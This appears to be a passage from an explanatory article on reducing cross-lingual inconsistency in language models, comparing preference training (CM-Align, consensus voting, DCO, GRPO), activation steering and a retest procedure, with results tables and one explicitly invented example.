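Preference training can also target the difference directly, but the developer has to decide which answer the model should give in every language. *CM-Align* (2025) uses English as the reference. The model writes several answers in each language, and training favours the one closest to a selected English answer over the one furthest from it.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, used a vote instead. They asked models multiple-choice questions about everyday culture in eight languages and trained them towards the answer given in the most languages. Most of the questions had no correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement between languages rose modestly, from 0.309 to 0.405 for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.409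 to 0.484 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.581 to 0.658 for Gemma 2 27B.

A third method, DCO, trains the model to give similar probabilities to equivalent answers in different languages. In trials that paired English with one other language, *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) found that DCO raised accuracy in the other language without lowering it in English.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared DCO and CM-Align with two methods that use an answer key. One simply trains the model on the correct answers. The other, a version of a method called GRPO, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus when the model is right in all 12 languages. The table shows the changes for Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points.

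| Training | Same fact right in all 12 languages | Same fact wrong in all 12 | Accuracy without answer options | General knowledge in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| Correct answers | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | −2.9 |
| DCO | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| GRPO | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | −2.1 |

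DCO improved consistency the most on multiple-choice questions, but the gain disappeared when the model had to answer without options, as it does in ordinary use. GRPO did best without options. All four methods reduced the model's general knowledge somewhat in the three languages with the least text, and CM-Align reduced it the most.

DCO also made the model consistently wrong more often. This effect was larger in OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English. The share of facts it got right in every language rose by 4.7 points and the share it got wrong in every language rose by 2.6 points, so more than a third of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

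These were undisputed facts from Wikidata, a public database. GRPO needs an answer key. A developer could write one for questions about the Bucha massacre, but it would be harder for the ownership of the Aegean islets, where the key would have to reward an answer that reports both claims.

### Steering internal activations

Steering changes the numbers a model computes while it is answering and leaves its training as it was. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem and colleagues looked for a direction in these activations that separates opposing political statements. They first rotated the activations for each language to line up with the English ones, so that one direction could serve for all. At each step, they then changed the activation *h* to

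h′ = h − γv

where *v* is the direction and γ is the strength of the correction. The strength is greatest when the model is most certain of its next word.

The average scores below are for 62 Political Compass statements, on a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
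| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

The distance between Portuguese and Zulu fell from 5.1 points to 1.7. But each score shrank to about a third of its original size, so the gap narrowed mainly because all the scores moved towards zero. That may be acceptable for opinions, but the midpoint between the evidence for a documented massacre and a denial of it is wrong, so steering would have to move those answers towards the evidence.

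The method has other limits. Aligning every language with English could import an English view of what counts as neutral. The researchers tested it only on two models with about 7 billion parameters and relied on automated measures to check that the answers were still well written. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

### When a smaller difference is misleading

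Translating every question into English without showing the user could make a chatbot's answers match in every language, but Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove "just a visible symptom" of state media's influence. In their experiment, scripted Chinese news also made the English answers somewhat more favourable to Beijing, so translation would pass that shift on to everyone. Auditors could also no longer find the influence by comparing answers across languages, and would have to compare them with the evidence or with answers from other companies' models.

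Matching English could also remove true information. If a developer trained a model to answer questions about the invention of radio in Russian as it does in other languages, its Russian answers would probably mention Popov, a serious claimant, less often. A vote among languages has the same weakness, because Russian has only one vote. For questions like this, the target answer should include every claimant with good evidence, whichever language the model learned about them in. English answers would then mention Popov more often.

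A model can score high on consistency without knowing the right answers. In the BordIRlines trial, Llama 3 1B answered consistently 93.5 per cent of the time when given no passages, more often than GPT-4o. But in English it named the right country only 42.9 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing (43.5 per cent). When Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason from each territory's religion and language, its consistency rose from 70.8 to 76.3 per cent, but its factual accuracy in English fell from 79.5 to 70.8 per cent.

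### The retest

After applying a remedy, a researcher should repeat the original audit with the same wordings and number of runs, and add questions that were not used in the training. The model should contradict itself less often, remain as accurate in every language, and retain facts it knew mainly in one language. The researcher should also count refusals, because a model can contradict itself less simply by refusing more questions.

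In this invented example, a developer tries two remedies on a model that answers in English, Russian and Kazakh.

| Invented results | Before | After training to match English | After retrieval in all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions with contradictory answers, out of 100 | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Contested questions refused in any language, out of 100 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct on settled facts in English, out of 100 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
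| Correct on settled facts in Russian, out of 100 | 82 | 92 | 86 |
| Correct on settled facts in Kazakh, out of 100 | 70 | 58 | 71 |
| Local facts given in the local language, out of 40 | 34 | 21 | 35 |

Training to match English removes the most contradictions, and average accuracy rises slightly, from 80.7 to 81.0 per cent. But the method fails the retest because Kazakh speakers get 12 more wrong answers and 13 local facts disappear, including Popov's claim to have invented the radio.

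Retrieval passes if the fall from 20 contradictions to 9 isn't due to chance. To check this, the researcher can count the questions whose result changed. Suppose 13 contradictions disappeared and 2 new ones appeared. If each change were equally likely to remove a contradiction or add one, at least 13 of the 15 changes would be removals about once in 270 tries.

Someone who reads all three languages should then review the nine remaining contradictions. If a Russian answer denies the Bucha massacre, the remedy needs more work, even if the totals look good. If the answers disagree about an island because one names the country that controls it and another names the country with the stronger legal claim, they may only need to make that distinction clear.
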